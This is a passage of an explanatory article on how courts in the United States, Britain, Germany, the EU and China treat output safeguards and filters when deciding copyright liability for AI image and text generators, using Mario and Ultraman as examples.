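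Tushnet, a legal scholar, thinks the ruling makes it harder to examine how well guardrails work, which she calls directionally wrong. She suggests a partial solution: if a company shows that it tried to prevent infringing images, the studios would have to show that its guardrails failed.

The sample of subscribers' prompts could be more useful than the lawyers' attempts because it should show how many people asked for a character by name and how many only described one. But if the parties choose prompts by searching for the characters' names, the sample would miss most people who simply wanted a picture of a plumber. The parties may also never publish it.

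### Safeguards as part of a fair use defence

In the United States, safeguards help developers most clearly in disputes about training. A developer that copied millions of pictures without permission usually has to show that the copying was fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office argued in its 2025 report on training that the amount copied counts less heavily against a developer if effective guardrails keep protected material out of the outputs. Courts don't have to follow the Office, but its reasoning is easy to apply. A developer that trains a model on pictures of Mario takes less from Nintendo if the model never outputs him than if it produces him on request.

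The Office didn't treat guardrails as a complete answer. It also worried about generators flooding a market with pictures that compete with the originals without copying any of them. A filter that blocked every picture of Mario would not help an illustrator who loses commissions to cheap generated pictures of original characters.

American courts have decided the question mainly for text. Contreras (2026) lists three rulings from trial courts as of July:

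- In a case over a legal research tool, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the court found no fair use, and the decision is on appeal.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered training a language model fair but not the creation of a general library from pirated books. The parties settled.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won on fair use. Contreras attributes this to poor lawyering by the authors and reads the judge as saying that training would usually be unfair.

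In the Anthropic case, the authors did not claim that infringing copies had reached users, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between its model and the public. The judge said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. That difference is a serious problem for an image company whose generator draws Mario when users haven't mentioned him.

Safeguards have also helped a company avoid an emergency order. Music publishers asked a court to restrict Anthropic's use of song lyrics while their lawsuit continued. The court refused in March 2025, partly because the parties' agreement about Claude's outputs already dealt with the alleged harm to the publishers' reputation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

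The main test for image generators may come in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which Karla Ortiz and other artists brought in 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and others. In August 2024 the judge let them pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work and that Stability AI induced infringement by distributing it. Part of that theory must now meet the standard in *Cox*. The court has scheduled summary judgment, when a judge can decide issues without a trial, for February 2027. If the judge accepts that the model is an infringing copy, adding a filter will not fix that, and the developer would need a licence, a fair use defence or a model that never learned the work.

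### Britain and Germany disagree about the model

Two European courts considered almost the same question within a week in November 2025. The High Court in London ruled first, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. It had also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them.

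That left the argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability AI had brought into Britain. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible under British law, but found that Stable Diffusion is not a copy of Getty's photographs because it does not store them. Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks, because some early versions had produced pictures with its watermarks. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on what counts as an infringing copy.

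A British company therefore has a practical reason to block problem prompts, since doing so may remove the dispute about outputs. The case does not establish how good a safeguard has to be, because the judge never had to decide the claim about outputs. It is also little help to the game studio, because a request for a plumber is not on any list of prompts to block.

The Munich Regional Court took the opposite view of models a few days later. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, because simple prompts could retrieve them, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover these copies. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model, and the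 users had asked simple questions. The judgment was open to appeal.

The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. The London case involved a model that had learned from a huge number of photographs but was not shown to contain any of them. The Munich judges saw nearly exact copies of lyrics. Mario falls in between, because a model can draw him reliably without reproducing any particular picture of him.

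If German courts applied the Munich reasoning to pictures, the company would probably be liable when the prompt "video game plumber" produced a picture of Mario. It would be harder to argue that a user had no part in the infringement if they had written a paragraph describing his cap and moustache. An output filter would prevent new infringing pictures, but the copy inside the model would remain. A company would then have more reason under German law to keep a work out of the model, or license it, than to hide it from users.

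### A promise to the European Commission

The European Union also addresses infringing outputs in a code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The copyright chapter commits signatories to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training material. Signatories also promise that their terms will prohibit infringing uses and, for open-source models, that the documentation will alert users to the prohibition.

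This rule is closer than most to what a client expects of an illustrator, because the developer has to act before anybody complains. It covers only infringing reproduction, so it still allows lawful copies. It doesn't set an error rate or a method for software to recognise parody. "Proportionate" presumably means that a small developer may do less than Google.

Developers that sign have easier dealings with regulators, and those that don't can try to show compliance in another way. Signing does not protect a developer from a copyright owner's lawsuit, so a company could keep its promise to the EU and still lose in a Munich court.

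### China's orders to filter

Chinese courts have dealt most directly with what a safeguard must achieve. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a service that drew Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, for its paying users. The company had not trained the model, and it obtained its pictures through another provider. The court still held it liable for copying and adapting the character.

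The court ordered the company to stop generating infringing pictures and to filter keywords well enough that ordinary prompts related to Ultraman would no longer produce them. The company had already blocked some words, but others still produced infringing pictures. The court declined to order the company to remove Ultraman from training data it did not control. It awarded only 10,000 yuan, roughly $1,400, and gave the company some credit for the steps it had taken after the lawsuit began.

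The court also criticised the company for lacking three things a careful provider should have: a way to complain, a warning to users about infringement and a clear label on its AI-generated pictures. The order leaves a gap for the game studio because it concerns prompts related to Ultraman. A similar order about Mario might cover his name and his brother's but not the words "video game plumber".

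A second case, in Hangzhou, involved a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained small add-on models to draw him, which other people could then use. The court found that the users had infringed directly and the platform had helped them. It held the platform at fault because the platform profited from the service, should have noticed such a famous character, and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the copying. An appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024, with damages of 30,000 yuan.

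On that approach, reasonable safeguards can protect a platform from liability for what its users do, which gives platforms a stronger incentive to adopt them than they have in the United States after *Cox*. The two rulings don't bind other Chinese courts, and both concern a character whom any moderator would recognise. A platform could more plausibly say it had no reason to know that users were copying an obscure picture-book unicorn, so that case would be easier to defend.
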